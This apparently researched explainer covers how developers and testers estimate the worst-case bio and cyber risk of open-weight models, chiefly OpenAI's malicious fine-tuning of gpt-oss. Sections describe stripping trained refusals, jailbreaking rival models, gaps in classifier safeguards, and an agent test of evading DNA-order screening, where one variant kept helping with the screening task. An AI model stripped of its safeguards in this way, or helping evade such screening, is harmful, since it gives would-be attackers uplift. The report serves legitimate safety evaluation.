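# Estimating the worst-case risk of open-weight AI models before release

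## What changes when a model's weights are public

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. Examples include Meta's Llama 4, DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss. A closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude, stays on computers under its developer's control, and users reach it over the internet. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the leading closed models less than a year ahead of the leading open ones in ability.

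Open release benefits people who can't afford to train a leading model, which costs hundreds of millions of dollars. With public weights, they can study a model, adapt it to a minority language or to medical note-taking, and keep sensitive data on their own machines. Defenders also use open models. Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, used them to investigate a break-in to its servers by OpenAI's agents because the safeguards on closed models blocked the work, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*.

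Once a model's weights are public, people with harmful aims can also use and modify it freely, and the developer cannot take it back from them. Before release, some developers and outside testers therefore try to estimate the most dangerous capability that a specified adversary could get from the model after modifying it. Most of these worst-case estimates concern biological weapons and cyberattacks.

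### Weights, training and access

A language model turns text into numbers, then multiplies and adds them many times to predict the next piece of text. The weights are the billions of numbers that determine how this calculation runs. During training, a computer gradually adjusts the weights until the predictions fit a huge body of text. What the model has learned is spread across all the weights, so an engineer cannot remove dangerous knowledge by deleting entries from a list of facts.

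Fine-tuning means continuing this training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. It changes the weights, and therefore the model's behaviour, for a small part of the original cost. Developers use it to turn a raw text predictor into an assistant and to teach the assistant to refuse dangerous requests. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta's staff collected harmful prompts and "borderline" prompts, which look alarming but are harmless, and trained the model on suitable answers to both. Without the borderline prompts, a model tends to refuse too much.

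Most people never handle the weights of the models they use. They type into an app, or their software sends requests through an application programming interface (API), a set of rules for communication between programs. In both cases the model runs on the developer's servers and the user receives only the output. Some developers also let customers fine-tune a model through the API without giving them the weights. Publishing the weights gives users more access than this, but it doesn't make the model fully open source, since developers usually keep the training data and training code private.

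### What the developer gives up

The developer of a hosted model can place safeguards both in the weights and around the model. *Risky Business*, by the non-profit NTI, describes OpenAI's use of trained refusals, automated monitoring of conversations about biology, account suspensions, and quick repair of any weakness discovered.

Much of the monitoring depends on classifiers, separate programs that judge whether a request or an answer is dangerous. OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes how the company sorted GPT-5 customers' requests by risk. An organisation that repeatedly reached the high level received an error and a warning email, and it lost access to the model if the requests continued past a set period, usually seven days. For serious violations, OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* also lists bans on a user's other accounts, steps to stop the same person opening new ones, and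 in some cases a referral to the police. OpenAI can also vary what a model refuses, and its *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes a stricter refusal boundary for users whom the company has flagged as a possible high risk.

All of this works because each request passes through the developer's computers. Someone who runs a downloaded copy on their own hardware sends the developer nothing, so the developer can't screen requests or notice a pattern of misuse, and has no account to close. The developer can publish a classifier alongside the weights, as Meta did with Llama Guard 3. In Meta's tests, it cut Llama 3's rule-breaking answers by 65% on average but also led to more refusals of harmless requests. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024), Meta's study of cyber risks, advises cloud companies that host Llama 3 to add the classifier, but anyone with a private copy can leave it out.

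Once a model's weights are public, its developer can publish a better version but cannot make anyone adopt it, whereas the host of a closed model can fix a fault for every user at once. Hugging Face can delete a model's page, which Bengio and colleagues note deters many casual misusers, but a determined person will find a copy elsewhere. Licences do little to prevent misuse. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, point to the alleged use of Meta's models for Chinese military purposes, which the licence explicitly forbade.

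Once a model is downloaded, only the safeguards in its weights remain, and trained refusals do not last long. Steph Guerra, whose team at the research institute RAND tested several open-weight models, says in RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026) that removing their safeguards was "actually pretty trivial and low-cost". Many people do not need to remove the refusals themselves, because others have already shared modified models. CBS News found more than 8,000 models on Hugging Face under the search term "abliterated", a label for models whose refusals somebody has removed. That count includes small models and near-duplicates, so it shows how common the practice is but gives little idea of the danger. Guerra also points out that closed models are not tamper-free. Users do talk them past their refusals, but the developer still has the other layers of protection when that happens.

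### Removing refusals and adding capability

An adversary with the weights can do two things. The first is anti-refusal training, which trains the model further to comply with requests it was trained to refuse and produces a helpful-only model. The second is to make the model better at the dangerous task itself, by training it on material from the relevant field or connecting it to tools such as web search. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's paper on gpt-oss, treats the two separately. It adds that the second can happen by accident, because someone who trains a model to be better at general science or security work may also make it better at harmful tasks.

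Removing refusals gives an adversary access to ability that the model already has. OpenAI's closed models show how much ability refusals can hide. In October 2026, the company offered approved laboratories GPT-Rosalind-6, a biology model that has the same weights as its main model, GPT-6 Astra, but a looser limit on what it answers. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 29.2% of the questions on a test of hazardous biological knowledge, while GPT-Rosalind-6 refused 9.4%. With refusals not counted as correct, GPT-6 Astra scored 63.3% and GPT-Rosalind-6 scored 78.3%. OpenAI had added no training data and done no new fine-tuning, so the 15-point difference reflects greater willingness to answer, not more knowledge.

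Removing a model's refusals takes modest skill and little money, and one person who does it can share the result with everyone. Raising its capability takes suitable data, computing power and people who know how to train models. Evaluators therefore have to state which adversary their worst-case estimate assumes. A test that only removes refusals may fairly estimate the risk from a lone amateur but seriously underestimate the risk from a well-funded group.

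### How testers describe dangerous capability

Developers usually judge a model against a capability threshold, a preset level of dangerous ability at which they commit to stronger measures or to not releasing the model. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, has a "High" level and a "Critical" level above it. A model reaches High in biology when it can give novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get otherwise, towards creating a known biological threat. In cybersecurity, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a Critical model as one that, with the right tools and access, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

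The biology threshold is based on uplift, which is how much better a person performs a task with the model than without it. To measure uplift, researchers might give two groups the same planning exercise and internet access, give only one group the model, and compare their scores. These studies are slow and expensive, and they stop well short of a real attack because researchers can't let the volunteers carry out their plans.

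Testers rely heavily on proxy evaluations, which use harmless tasks that need the same skills as a harmful one. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (2025) describes a typical example, in which testers planted errors in published laboratory protocols and checked whether the model could find and correct them. Someone making a pathogen would need this troubleshooting skill, as would biologists doing legitimate work. A good result is limited evidence that the model could help an attacker succeed, because troubleshooting is only one of the skills an attacker needs. Guerra also describes information from a model as one small step in a long process that includes getting materials, producing the agent and releasing it.

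A score also depends on elicitation, which means using prompting, tools, repeated attempts or further training to get a model to show its full ability. The UK AI Security Institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra, a successor to GPT-6 Astra, on a simulated company network, without the cyber guardrails of the public version. The model broke through in all 12 attempts, although Mathur notes in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a set-up error had started it further inside the network than the researchers intended. The institute stressed that its results showed the model's minimum capability, not its upper limit, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The elicitation gap is the difference between the ability a test draws out of a model and what a more capable or persistent actor could draw out.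 This gap is a particular worry for open weights because an adversary can keep working on the model long after the few weeks testers have.

A result can be judged by absolute or marginal risk. Absolute risk is the risk a model poses in itself, measured against a fixed threshold. Marginal risk is the risk a release adds to what existing models and tools already make possible. Suppose a developer sets its threshold at 80% on some test, its new model scores 85%, and an open model already in circulation scores 84%. The new model is over the threshold but scores only one point higher than the existing model. Bengio and colleagues warn that many small additions can add up to a large increase in total risk, and developers disagree about how much weight to give marginal risk.

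### One checkpoint, several sets of safeguards

Evaluators of a closed model normally judge the weights, classifiers, monitoring and access rules together. OpenAI could therefore release GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026 even though it had rated the model High in biology and Critical in cybersecurity. In the system card, the safety document that accompanies the model, OpenAI justified the release by citing safeguards, monitoring and restricted access to the more permissive versions, as quoted at length in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. If the weights had been public, OpenAI would have had the same capability findings but none of the measures that made them acceptable.

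SecureBio, a non-profit that assesses biological risks, received access to GPT-6.2 Astra on October 26, three weeks before the public release. It tested variants that shared a checkpoint (a saved state of the weights) but had different safeguards. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) includes a test of whether an AI agent can get past the commercial software that DNA manufacturers use to screen orders for hazardous sequences.

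| Configuration | Trained refusals | Biological classifiers | Requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production safeguards | Present | On | 100% |
| Classifiers off, first version | Present | Off | 2.1% |
| Classifiers off, updated version | Present | Off | 100% |
| "Railfree" variant | Absent | Off | 0% |

"Railfree" is another word for helpful-only. This variant scored 69.8% on the task, close to the 72.8% of the railfree GPT-6 Astra.

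SecureBio treated the 2.1% as its most consequential finding. With the classifiers on, the system blocked every request, so an ordinary customer would not have noticed the fault. With them off, the refusals trained into the weights hardly worked on this task. In some cases the model replaced the hazardous sequence with a harmless one and kept helping, which SecureBio thought could still help an attacker. The fault mattered because a user might trick the classifiers, and because OpenAI switches them off for some trusted customers. SecureBio reported the behaviour on October 30, and OpenAI supplied a version that refused every time.

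This is how the process should work for a closed model. An outsider found a flaw in one layer, another layer covered it in the meantime, and the developer fixed it before launch, though it could also have fixed it afterward.

If the weights were public, the railfree variant would be the relevant one. A downloader would start with something like the versions without classifiers, and it would make little difference whether those versions refused 2% or 100% of the time, since anti-refusal training would remove the refusals either way. The 69.8% figure would therefore still apply, and it would be a lower bound, because none of SecureBio's variants had extra training to make it better at biology. The same holds for SecureBio's knowledge tests, which leave refused questions out of the score. On a test about practical problems in virology, the first version without classifiers scored about 61%,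 against an expert baseline of 21.6%. SecureBio cautions that such scores do not describe the help available to users under production safeguards, but they come much closer to describing the help available from open weights.

SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found the same split in an earlier OpenAI model. The launch candidate refused the screening task outright, while the railfree version got the highest score recorded on it up to then. Good testing of a closed model can therefore produce data for a worst-case estimate, but the release decision does not have to depend on that estimate.

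### What open-weight developers reported before August 2025

Until OpenAI published its gpt-oss paper in August 2025, the safety sections of open-weight releases mostly reported tests of the model as released, usually measuring how often it refused unsafe prompts. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* is a thorough example. Meta used more than 4,000 prompts for each capability or language and reported a violation rate (the share of answers that broke its safety policy) and a false refusal rate (the share of harmless requests that the model refused). Its red team, the staff who attack a model to find weaknesses, focused on attacks through prompts.

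Besides testing refusals, Meta ran two uplift studies. In the cyber study, 62 volunteers from inside the company, half of them experts in offensive security and half novices, attempted a simulated hacking challenge with only the internet. They then attempted another of similar difficulty with the internet and Llama 3 405B, the largest model in the family. Neither group did significantly better with the model. Because everyone worked without the model first, the study can't separate the model's effect from the effects of practice and any difference between the two challenges. Practice would have made the model look more useful than it was, so the null result is still somewhat credible.

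In Meta's study of chemical and biological weapons, teams of two spent six hours writing a plan for a fictitious attack, from obtaining an agent to delivering it. The teams had either no formal training or a moderate amount. The control group had only the internet, while the other teams also had Llama 3 with web search, tools for running code, and hundreds of relevant scientific papers. Specialists scored each plan for accuracy, detail, avoidance of detection and likelihood of success. Meta found no significant uplift, overall or in any subgroup, and concluded that release carried a low risk of increasing the danger of such attacks.

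That result was similar to others of its time. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) reviewed the early studies and found that every one with an internet-only comparison reported no significant increase in risk. A much-discussed study by Soice and colleagues suggested potential for uplift but had no such comparison. These findings describe the models of 2023 and 2024 and quickly became outdated. During 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues, several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could no longer rule out meaningful help to novices. Meta's practice did not become standard, even at Meta. Özcan and colleagues note that the company released Llama 4 in 2025 without a public assessment against its own safety framework.

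The uplift studies in the Llama 3 paper measured what people could do with the model, and Meta made some effort to elicit its capabilities by adding tools and papers. But the studies used Llama 3 as Meta had built it and didn't account for an adversary who trains the model further. For a worst-case estimate, they give only a loose lower bound on the possible uplift.

The refusal rate records how one set of weights responds to unsafe requests. Anti-refusal training changes that response, so the rate doesn't show how dangerous the model would be without its refusals. Two models with the same thin layer of refusal training might each refuse 99% of dangerous prompts, even if one has expert knowledge of virology and the other has almost none. With the refusals removed, the first would be a hazard, while the second would give poor answers to dangerous questions. Wallace and colleagues say the key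 flaw in earlier reporting is that evaluations study only the released version. They instead fine-tuned the model as an adversary would and tested the result, a method they call malicious fine-tuning.

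## gpt-oss: the adversary OpenAI assumed and the biology tests

OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b on August 5, 2025. Both are text-only reasoning models, which work through a problem in a long chain of written steps before answering. The larger one has about 117 billion weights but runs on a single graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the safety document published with the models, lists two questions that the company investigated before release. The first, about absolute risk, was whether an adversary could fine-tune gpt-oss-120b to reach the High level of the Preparedness Framework in biology or cybersecurity. The second, about marginal risk, was whether the release would significantly advance what open models could already do in biology.

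Wallace and colleagues used malicious fine-tuning (MFT) to answer both. They trained a nearly finished version of gpt-oss-120b to be as dangerous as they could, then compared it with other models and with human experts. They left out AI self-improvement, the third risk the framework tracks, because gpt-oss was far from High there and a little extra training was unlikely to change that. They did not apply MFT to gpt-oss-20b because it is the weaker model, so "gpt-oss" below means gpt-oss-120b.

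### The assumed adversary

Wallace and colleagues assumed an adversary with machine-learning expertise and strong infrastructure for training models. This adversary can collect data on the dangerous subject, spend a seven-figure sum in US dollars on computing, and do substantial further training on a finished model, but doesn't have the expertise and computing power to build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch.

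The last condition is there because a group that could build its own equivalent would gain little from OpenAI's weights. The budget alone doesn't exclude such a group, though. OpenAI reports that training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million processor-hours on Nvidia H100s. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, that would cost $4.2 million, which is also a seven-figure sum. This adversary probably lacks the data, the know-how, and the money for the experiments and failed runs that come before a successful one.

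OpenAI's biology threshold is about help for novices, but a test of that help has to assume a skilled adversary, because a novice who could not carry out this training could still download a model that a skilled person had modified and shared. Wallace and colleagues also point out that assembling some of their training data took more expertise than a novice is likely to have, which makes their result closer to an upper bound for novices working alone.

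The testers had some advantages over the adversary they described. They used OpenAI's own training software, its most effective methods and some of its unpublished data. The test may therefore overestimate the danger from an adversary with a seven-figure budget and ordinary tools. It is less informative about the danger from a government programme with a hundred times the money.

### What "High" means in biology

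The Preparedness Framework defines High capabilities as those that "significantly increase existing risk vectors for severe harm". In biology, this means giving novices meaningful uplift towards creating a known biological threat.

To reach High, a model must offer novices more help than a library could, but it need not help anyone invent a new pathogen. A model that only saves trained virologists time would not reach High on that basis, because the definition concerns novices.

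OpenAI decides whether a model meets this definition by weighing test results together with threat models, available safeguards and other evidence, rather than applying a cutoff score. In August 2025, two of its closed models served as reference points. OpenAI had judged o3, a reasoning model, to be below High, and had treated ChatGPT Agent, released in July 2025, as High in biology. Biology was the first of the framework's categories in which OpenAI had treated any model as High, so Wallace and colleagues considered it especially important to test gpt-oss there.

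### Removing refusals, then training on biology

Both kinds of training relied mainly on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The main alternative, supervised fine-tuning, trains the model to imitate examples of good answers.

For anti-refusal training, the testers rewarded answers that complied with unsafe requests. The refusal rate on such requests fell to nearly 0%, while the model could keep its performance on general tests such as GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. This matters for a worst-case estimate because if the training had damaged the model's reasoning, every later test would have made gpt-oss look safer than it was.

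The testers then trained the model on biology tasks with access to a web browser, and it learned to alternate between reasoning, searching and reading what it found. They focused on browsing because OpenAI had previously found that it substantially raises scores on biology tests. The tasks came from public and in-house sources, including material from human experts. In early experiments, the model was furthest behind experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols (the step-by-step instructions for an experiment), so the testers added practice in that skill. They published only an outline of the procedure and did not release the modified weights.

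OpenAI chose reinforcement learning partly because it had already used this kind of training to teach gpt-oss to reason, and more of it can add skills while largely preserving the way the model reasons. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate answers from another source, can disturb that reasoning. Wallace and colleagues tried it only briefly, on cybersecurity tasks, and it helped little. Because gpt-oss had already been through a great deal of reinforcement learning, they expected more of it to bring targeted improvements in the areas they trained rather than dramatic gains.

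This choice affects what the test can find. Reinforcement learning is good at teaching a model to better use what it knows or can look up, but it is a slow way to teach many new facts, because the model has to produce a good answer by itself before the training can reward it. An adversary who wanted to fill gaps in the model's knowledge would more likely continue its pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text.

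### Four tests and their human baselines

OpenAI ran four biology tests of its own. Two cover how to troubleshoot experiments in general, and two cover the stages of making a biological weapon.

ProtocolQA tests whether a model can repair a faulty experiment. Each of its 108 questions presents a commonly published protocol with a serious error added, describes the disappointing result and asks how to fix the procedure. The original test was multiple choice, but OpenAI asked for short written answers, which are harder to guess, and had a language model grade them. OpenAI also gave the test to 19 scientists with PhDs and more than a year of laboratory experience. Wallace and colleagues describe the human baseline of 54% as the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. In the model card, OpenAI calls it a consensus score and puts the median expert at 42%.

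ProtocolQA uses public protocols, so a model may have seen the correct versions in training. OpenAI therefore built TroubleshootingBench and first used it on gpt-oss. Experts wrote down procedures that they had used themselves and that nobody could find online. They then introduced errors that people learn to avoid through practice, such as breaking up a tissue sample the wrong way. After quality checks, 52 protocols remained, with three questions each. Twelve experts with PhDs answered one question per protocol, and the models answered the same 52 questions. Even the expert at the 80th percentile scored only 36.4%.

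The Tacit Knowledge test uses multiple-choice questions about what practitioners learn from experience or colleagues and rarely write down. OpenAI built the test with Gryphon Scientific, a firm with experience of dangerous biological agents in national security work, and never published it. The questions span five stages: forming the idea, acquiring the agent, producing more of it, preparing it for use and releasing it. The 80% baseline is again a consensus score, based on the answer that most experts chose for each question. Consensus scores are usually higher than individual scores because experts make different mistakes. OpenAI reports a score of 63% for an individual expert at the 80th percentile.

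Gryphon Free Response covers the same five stages but asks for long written answers, which a language model grades against detailed rubrics. The expert baseline is about 20%. The released gpt-oss refused a substantial share of questions on this test but not on the other three.

### What each step of the training added

Wallace and colleagues tested gpt-oss at several points, so readers can separate the effect of removing refusals from the effects of browsing and biology training. All scores are percentages.

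| Test | Human baseline | Original gpt-oss | Refusals removed | With browsing added | With biology training added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA | 54 | 26.5 | 22.5 | 25.6 | 28.2 |
| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4 | 23.0 | 23.7 | 24.6 | 25.7 |
| Tacit Knowledge | 80 | 68.0 | 67.0 | 75.4 | 75.7 |
| Gryphon Free Response | 20 | 0.0 | 62.5 | 66.9 | 71.5 |

Removing refusals raised the score most on Gryphon Free Response, from 0.0% to 62.5%, which is above the human baseline. Someone who tested only the released model would have concluded that it could not help with these questions. On the other tests, scores changed little because the model had seldom refused.

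On Tacit Knowledge, browsing raised the score by 8.4 points, while the biology training added only 0.3. This makes sense because some of the answers require finding out who wrote a particular paper. People who can't train a model could still get much of this improvement, because OpenAI had already taught the released gpt-oss to use a browsing tool and a downloader only has to connect one.

The biology training itself added between 0.3 and 4.6 points. The small gains on the troubleshooting tests are hard to distinguish from noise. Over the whole procedure, gpt-oss gained 1.7 points on ProtocolQA, or about two more correct answers out of 108, and 2.7 points on TroubleshootingBench, or between one and two more out of 52. The ProtocolQA score barely moved even though the testers had added practice material for exactly this skill, and training on tasks that resemble a test usually raises the score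 by more than it raises real ability.

This may be because a model of this size had little more ability to draw out, in which case the test came close to the worst case, or because the training was too limited to draw out the rest. The scores alone aren't enough to tell which. The cybersecurity tests somewhat support the first explanation, since further training added little there too, but they used the same general method and so share its weaknesses.

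The choice of human baseline also affects how alarming the results look. On Tacit Knowledge, gpt-oss never reached the consensus score of 80%, but even the original model beat the individual expert at the 80th percentile.

### Comparison with o3 and the open models

To judge absolute risk, OpenAI compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with o3, which it had already placed below High. OpenAI used a helpful-only version of o3 with browsing to approximate what an adversary might get by tricking the hosted model or splitting a dangerous request into harmless-looking parts.

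To judge marginal risk, it used three open-weight models from Chinese companies: DeepSeek R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking. These ran without browsing and without further training. Where they refused, the testers used jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusals, and sampled repeated answers. Wallace and colleagues report these scores, again in percentages:

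| Test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss | o3 | DeepSeek R1-0528 | Kimi K2 | Qwen3 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA | 28.2 | 39.2 | 23.8 | 15.4 | 22.1 |
| TroubleshootingBench | 25.7 | 32.2 | 18.4 | 18.3 | 16.7 |
| Tacit Knowledge | 75.7 | 76.9 | 68.7 | 74.6 | 67.8 |
| Gryphon Free Response | 71.5 | 72.0 | 74.4 | 66.6 | 76.8 |

o3 is ahead on all four tests, clearly on the two troubleshooting tests and by about a point on the others. The paper's text contradicts its own chart on one detail, since it puts the fine-tuned gpt-oss one point above o3 on Tacit Knowledge. The model card agrees with the chart and ranks o3 first. The difference is too small to affect the conclusion.

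OpenAI reasoned from these scores that gpt-oss was below High even after malicious fine-tuning, because it was below o3 and o3 was below High. The argument holds only if the tests measure what matters for the threshold. It also doesn't show how far below High gpt-oss is. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, describes o3 as close to High in its *gpt-oss methodology review* (2025) and notes that OpenAI has not published its thresholds.

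The comparison with the open models is less one-sided. On Gryphon Free Response, gpt-oss scored below both R1 and Qwen3, though Wallace and colleagues consider the differences to be within the noise. On Tacit Knowledge, Kimi K2 came within about a point of gpt-oss. On ProtocolQA, gpt-oss was 4.4 points ahead of R1. Its clearest lead was on TroubleshootingBench, where it answered about 40% more questions correctly than the best rival. That lead was statistically significant, as was the original gpt-oss's.

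OpenAI concluded that on most tests another open model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss, so the release would not significantly advance the frontier. The closest rival varied by test: Kimi K2 on Tacit Knowledge, Qwen3 on Gryphon Free Response and R1 on the two troubleshooting tests. None of them matched gpt-oss on every test, but OpenAI's way of counting is reasonable because an adversary could download all three and use each for what it does best. The exception, TroubleshootingBench, still matters because it is the test that a model is least able to pass by remembering published text.

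### SecureBio's external tests

OpenAI also worked with SecureBio, which ran four more tests. The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test covers the knowledge needed to work with a set of pathogens chosen by experts. The Molecular Biology Capabilities Test has 200 questions on common laboratory methods. World-Class Biology has 70 open questions that require rare expertise or the ability to infer the outcome of unusual biological interactions.

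The fourth, the Virology Capabilities Test, covers practical problems in virology laboratories. SecureBio designed it around methods with both peaceful and harmful uses and left out overtly hazardous material. Many of its 322 questions include images, which gpt-oss cannot process, so all the models answered a subset of 101 text-only questions. Human experts average 22% on the original test, but that figure doesn't apply exactly to the subset.

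Averaged over the four tests, the fine-tuned gpt-oss performed about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with browsing. The similar score to o3 makes this weaker support for OpenAI's argument than OpenAI's own tests gave. But SecureBio's assessment also included longer design problems, tasks for AI agents and manual probing by experts, and according to OpenAI it found gpt-oss below o3 in overall reliability and depth.

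The external comparison corrects one unfairness in the internal tests by letting R1 browse. OpenAI did this by testing Perplexity Deep Research, a commercial research tool that Perplexity had implied was built on R1. Nobody outside Perplexity knew exactly how the company had adapted the model, so the comparison is approximate. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 came out too late for SecureBio to include, so OpenAI compared them with gpt-oss on its own tests and found them competitive.

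### Majority voting and less biology data

The testers also checked whether an adversary could get better answers by spending more on computing. They had the model answer each Tacit Knowledge question many times independently and took the most common answer, but this did not improve the score.

The arithmetic of voting helps explain this. If a model picks the right answer to a two-option question 60% of the time, the majority of nine votes is right about 73% of the time. If it picks the right answer only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 27% of the time. Voting therefore corrects random slips but reinforces consistent mistakes. The flat result suggests that gpt-oss's remaining errors were mostly consistent, or that gains on some questions cancelled losses on others. In either case, an adversary would not learn much more by asking the same question a hundred times. The experiment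 covers only this technique. Voting doesn't work well for long written answers, and Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that other methods, such as having a second model choose the best answer, might have done better.

The other side experiment tested whether roughly halving the training data from several ordinary biology collections had made gpt-oss worse at biology. OpenAI had also filtered out harmful text, especially on hazardous biology. The testers compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model that performs about equally well on general tests but whose biology data OpenAI had not reduced in this way. They gave o4-mini the same anti-refusal training and expected it to do better on biology, but it didn't. The biology scores of gpt-oss were in line with its general ability.

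Wallace and colleagues conclude from this that reducing the data was not an easy way to make the model safer, and that an adversary may not gain much quickly by adding biology data back. The second conclusion goes further than the experiment supports. The two models differ in more than their biology data, so some other difference could have hidden an effect. Halving ordinary biology text is also very different from removing hazardous documents. A fact that appears in a thousand documents will still appear in about five hundred after halving, whereas a fact found in only a few documents can disappear if a filter catches them all. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about removing hazardous documents, or about the stronger filtering that other researchers have tried.

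### Which way the estimate errs

OpenAI called its result a worst-case estimate, but several features of the tests make it higher or lower than the true worst case. These features affect the estimates of marginal and absolute risk differently.

The competing open models were not fine-tuned, and in the internal tests they had no browser. This exaggerates the marginal risk of gpt-oss, because an adversary could improve those models as well. Once its refusals had been removed, browsing and biology training raised gpt-oss's score by 8.7 points on Tacit Knowledge, 5.7 on ProtocolQA and 2.0 on TroubleshootingBench. As a rough estimate, the same gains would put R1 ahead of gpt-oss on the first two tests but leave it more than 5 points behind on TroubleshootingBench. The lead on TroubleshootingBench is therefore probably real, while the other two may result from the unequal treatment. Absolute risk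 is unaffected, since training a competing model does not make gpt-oss any safer.

Test scores also don't measure how easy a model is to use or how often it makes things up, which Wallace and colleagues list among the study's limitations. gpt-oss fits on one processor, while R1 and Kimi K2 are several times larger, so more people can run and retrain gpt-oss privately. That raises its marginal risk, even where its scores are no better.

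High describes what novices could do with the model's help. As a proxy for testing novices, OpenAI tested whether the model could match experts on written problems. A high score can overstate the danger, because written advice is only one small step towards a weapon. But a novice may benefit from an assistant that is much worse than an expert, so a low score can understate the danger. A model that fixes 28% of faulty protocols might help someone who could fix none, though that person would have trouble telling the good advice from the bad.

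Most public multiple-choice tests also can no longer separate a dangerous model from an ordinary one. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?*, from the research group Epoch AI, finds that models quickly approached perfect scores on these tests and now clearly exceed expert baselines. Gryphon Free Response isn't multiple choice, but it has a similar problem, because gpt-oss and all its rivals scored more than three times the human baseline. OpenAI's case that gpt-oss was below High therefore depends mainly on the two troubleshooting tests, where models still fell short of experts. OpenAI also points out that gpt-oss is of limited use in a laboratory because it cannot see images, though an adversary could partly get around this by pairing it with a model that can.

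OpenAI did not train the model on the documents it had filtered out, so its estimate of absolute risk is too low. An adversary with a seven-figure budget could collect similar documents and continue the pretraining, and Wallace and colleagues accept that this might yield more than reinforcement learning did. Web browsing makes up for some of the missing knowledge, but the testers had to block certain websites to stop the model from finding the answers. A real adversary would face no such block, so the scores probably understate how much the model could help with published protocols.

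The training dataset was also small and covered only some of the relevant skills, and the model used simple tools. In other research, models have performed better when a program tracks progress and assigns subtasks to several copies of the model. The limited data and simple tools again make the absolute estimate too low. The quality of OpenAI's staff and training methods has the opposite effect, because few adversaries could have matched it in 2025.

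The evidence is therefore stronger for the claim about marginal risk than for the one about absolute risk. The unequal treatment of the rivals mostly made gpt-oss look riskier by comparison, yet it still clearly led on only one of the four internal tests. For absolute risk, most of the known omissions make the model look less capable than a patient adversary could make it, and nobody outside OpenAI can tell how far its scores were from the High threshold.

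## gpt-oss: the cybersecurity tests

OpenAI also used malicious fine-tuning to estimate how much gpt-oss could help with cyberattacks. It assumed the same adversary as in biology but a different danger. The biology threshold concerns novices, whereas Wallace and colleagues expected most catastrophic harm in cybersecurity to come from advanced attackers using AI to work at a much larger scale. To make that possible, a model has to do much of the attackers' work itself, not just help them write code.

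OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) defines a model as High in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations. A model could do this by automating either whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery and exploitation of software flaws that matter in real operations.

### Capture-the-flag challenges and cyber ranges

A capture-the-flag (CTF) challenge is a security puzzle in which a player exploits a deliberate weakness to find a secret piece of text, the flag. The player might have to take over a faulty web server, work out what an unfamiliar program does, or break a badly designed cipher. Grading is simple because the player either finds the flag or doesn't. OpenAI took its challenges from public competitions, and an in-house expert judged whether each called for high-school, collegiate or professional skills. OpenAI required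 the collegiate and professional challenges to involve at least two exploitation steps in a row, so that copying a textbook example would not solve them.

A cyber range is a simulated network of computers. The model gets a goal and has to plan a route to it, find weaknesses along the way, and use each one to reach the next. OpenAI used five ranges, four easy and one of medium difficulty. In the medium one, the model had to exploit several flaws in an online shop and move between several machines. OpenAI ran 30 attempts at each range in each of three versions: with only the goal and a login key, with a rough plan as a hint, and with part of the code for a solution.

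Both kinds of test are easier than a real attack. A CTF challenge has a prepared path to the flag, and the ranges had no defenders and little of the clutter of a network in daily use. OpenAI had no human baseline for either, but Wallace and colleagues expected a professional to solve all the ranges and most of the CTF challenges. They treated a poor score as strong evidence that a model lacked skills it would need to attack on its own, but they did not treat a good score as proof that it had reached High.

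### Training without the answers

The testers trained gpt-oss on 264 challenges from the high-school and collegiate sets and from a group that nobody had sorted by level. They kept the professional set for the final test. To decide when to stop training, they used Cybench, a public collection of CTF challenges, minus those that overlapped with their other sets. As in the biology tests, they relied on reinforcement learning. The model worked at a command line in an isolated environment with common security-testing tools and could browse the web.

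Players publish their solutions after a competition, so a model with web access could look up the answers. The testers had o3 search several times for every website that held a challenge's solution or source code, and they blocked all those sites. They also blocked any page that contained the flag or the name of the challenge, except for a few names that were ordinary security terms. They saw no cheating through the browser afterwards. As in the biology tests, a real attacker would face no such blocks.

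The training data had a larger gap. It covered cryptography well but, as Wallace and colleagues acknowledge, included no real-world zero-days, which are flaws still unknown to the software's maintainers. The testers therefore trained the model on puzzles, but one of the two routes to High involves flaws in software that people actually use. An adversary with a seven-figure budget could assemble training tasks from real software.

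### A small gain and no solved ranges

OpenAI made 16 attempts at each CTF challenge and reported pass@12, the chance that at least one of 12 attempts succeeds. This scoring is generous because a model can get full credit for a challenge it usually fails.

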